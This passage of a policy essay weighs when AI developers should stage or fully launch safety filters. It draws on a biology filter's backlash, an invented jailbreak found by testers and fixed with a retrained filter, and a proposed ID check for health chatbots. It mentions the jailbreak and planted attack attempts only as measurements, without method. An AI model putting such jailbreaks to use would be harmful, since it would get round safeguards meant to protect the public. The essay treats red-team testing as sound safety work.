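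A serious chance of immediate injury is a much stronger reason to stage a reversible measure. A filter on a hospital's AI system might block a doctor's question about a poisoned child, and restoring the old setting the next morning would not help that child. The developer could exempt emergency departments or make sure that a capable model takes over. If neither is possible, it should first run the filter without letting it block anything, then try it in a few hospitals with staff ready to step in.

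Starting a measure in full may also provoke enough opposition to end it, even if it would have survived a gradual introduction. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, shows how strong opposition to Fable 5's filter could be. The writer feared that Anthropic's claims about biological risk would lead to harsh regulation, and imagined a rule requiring every new model to block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. That is one person's opinion, but the drug-industry press also described a backlash.

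Promising an end date may not win such critics over. Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law with no end date, a fixed end date or an end date that depended on an evaluation. The end dates did not increase support overall. Liberals became more willing to support conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal ones. The pattern in Congress seems more encouraging. Underhill and Ayres cite a study by Fagan and Bilgel of 1,025 bills from 2007 to 2009, in which 13% of the bills with time limits passed, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. The two groups may have differed in other ways, though.

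Quick corrections may do more than staging to reduce opposition. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard on requests about developing advanced AI. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible starting that week and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". A developer that corrects obvious mistakes this quickly gives critics less reason to demand that it drop the whole measure.

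Staging can be right if the danger of losing the measure is still large. A safeguard might have an average benefit of 8 units a month over three years. A three-month trial on a tenth of users would give up 21.6 units. If a full start carries a 25% chance that opposition ends the measure after three months, and a trial cuts this to 5%, the trial prevents an expected loss of 52.8 units. But nobody can estimate those chances well, and a developer that dislikes a safeguard could always claim that users would revolt.

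### A short decision procedure

A developer or regulator could ask these questions in order:

1. Could the change give anyone dangerous information, tools or materials that the present safeguards would have blocked? If so, stage it, with a gate before each step, or reject it.
2. Could the change seriously injure people, or do other grave and lasting harm, before somebody withdraws it? If so, redesign it or stage it.
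3. Is the change likely to do more good than harm, including any lesser effects that remain after withdrawal? If not, do not introduce it yet.
4. Can somebody measure the results soon while the change covers everyone? If not, keep a small random comparison group.
5. Are there enough staff? If not, introduce only the parts that need staff in stages.
6. Is opposition likely to end the measure for good? If there is real evidence of this, compare that loss with the cost of delay.

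A change that passes should start in full. Before it does, the developer should publish the review date, the results that would lead to withdrawal, who will decide, and what happens if the evaluation is missing.

In the first invented proposal, a company's testers have found a new jailbreak in its biology filter. A retrained version stops the jailbreak in 97 of 100 planted attempts, compared with 20 for the old version, and still blocks everything dangerous that the old version blocked. Wrongful blocks would rise from 0.05% to 0.08% of requests, or by 3,000 a month if the company receives 10 million requests. A weaker model would answer those requests instead. The company should switch the new version on for everyone today, because nobody gains access to anything dangerous, the harm to users is small, and both error rates can be measured on live traffic and planted questions.

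The company sets a review for 30 days later. It will restore the old version if wrongful blocks exceed 0.2% or if the new version stops fewer than 80% of a fresh set of planted attempts. Anthropic made a similar trade-off in cybersecurity when it brought back Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks one technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

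The second proposal would require anyone who asks a health chatbot about infectious diseases to upload a government ID. The company could switch the check off in a day, so it looks just as reversible. But someone with an embarrassing infection might stop asking and delay treatment, and a verification firm would hold copies of people's documents. These harms could be serious, and the benefit is doubtful because most of the questions come from patients.

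This ID check should start with a random 2% of accounts for four weeks. The company would extend it only if those users kept asking health questions nearly as often as everyone else, and if an auditor confirmed that the firm had deleted the ID documents. The trial could not show whether the check deters attackers, who could use another account. If patients stopped asking, the company could require ID only for detailed laboratory work with viruses. Patients rarely need that kind of help, so the narrower check could start for everyone at once.
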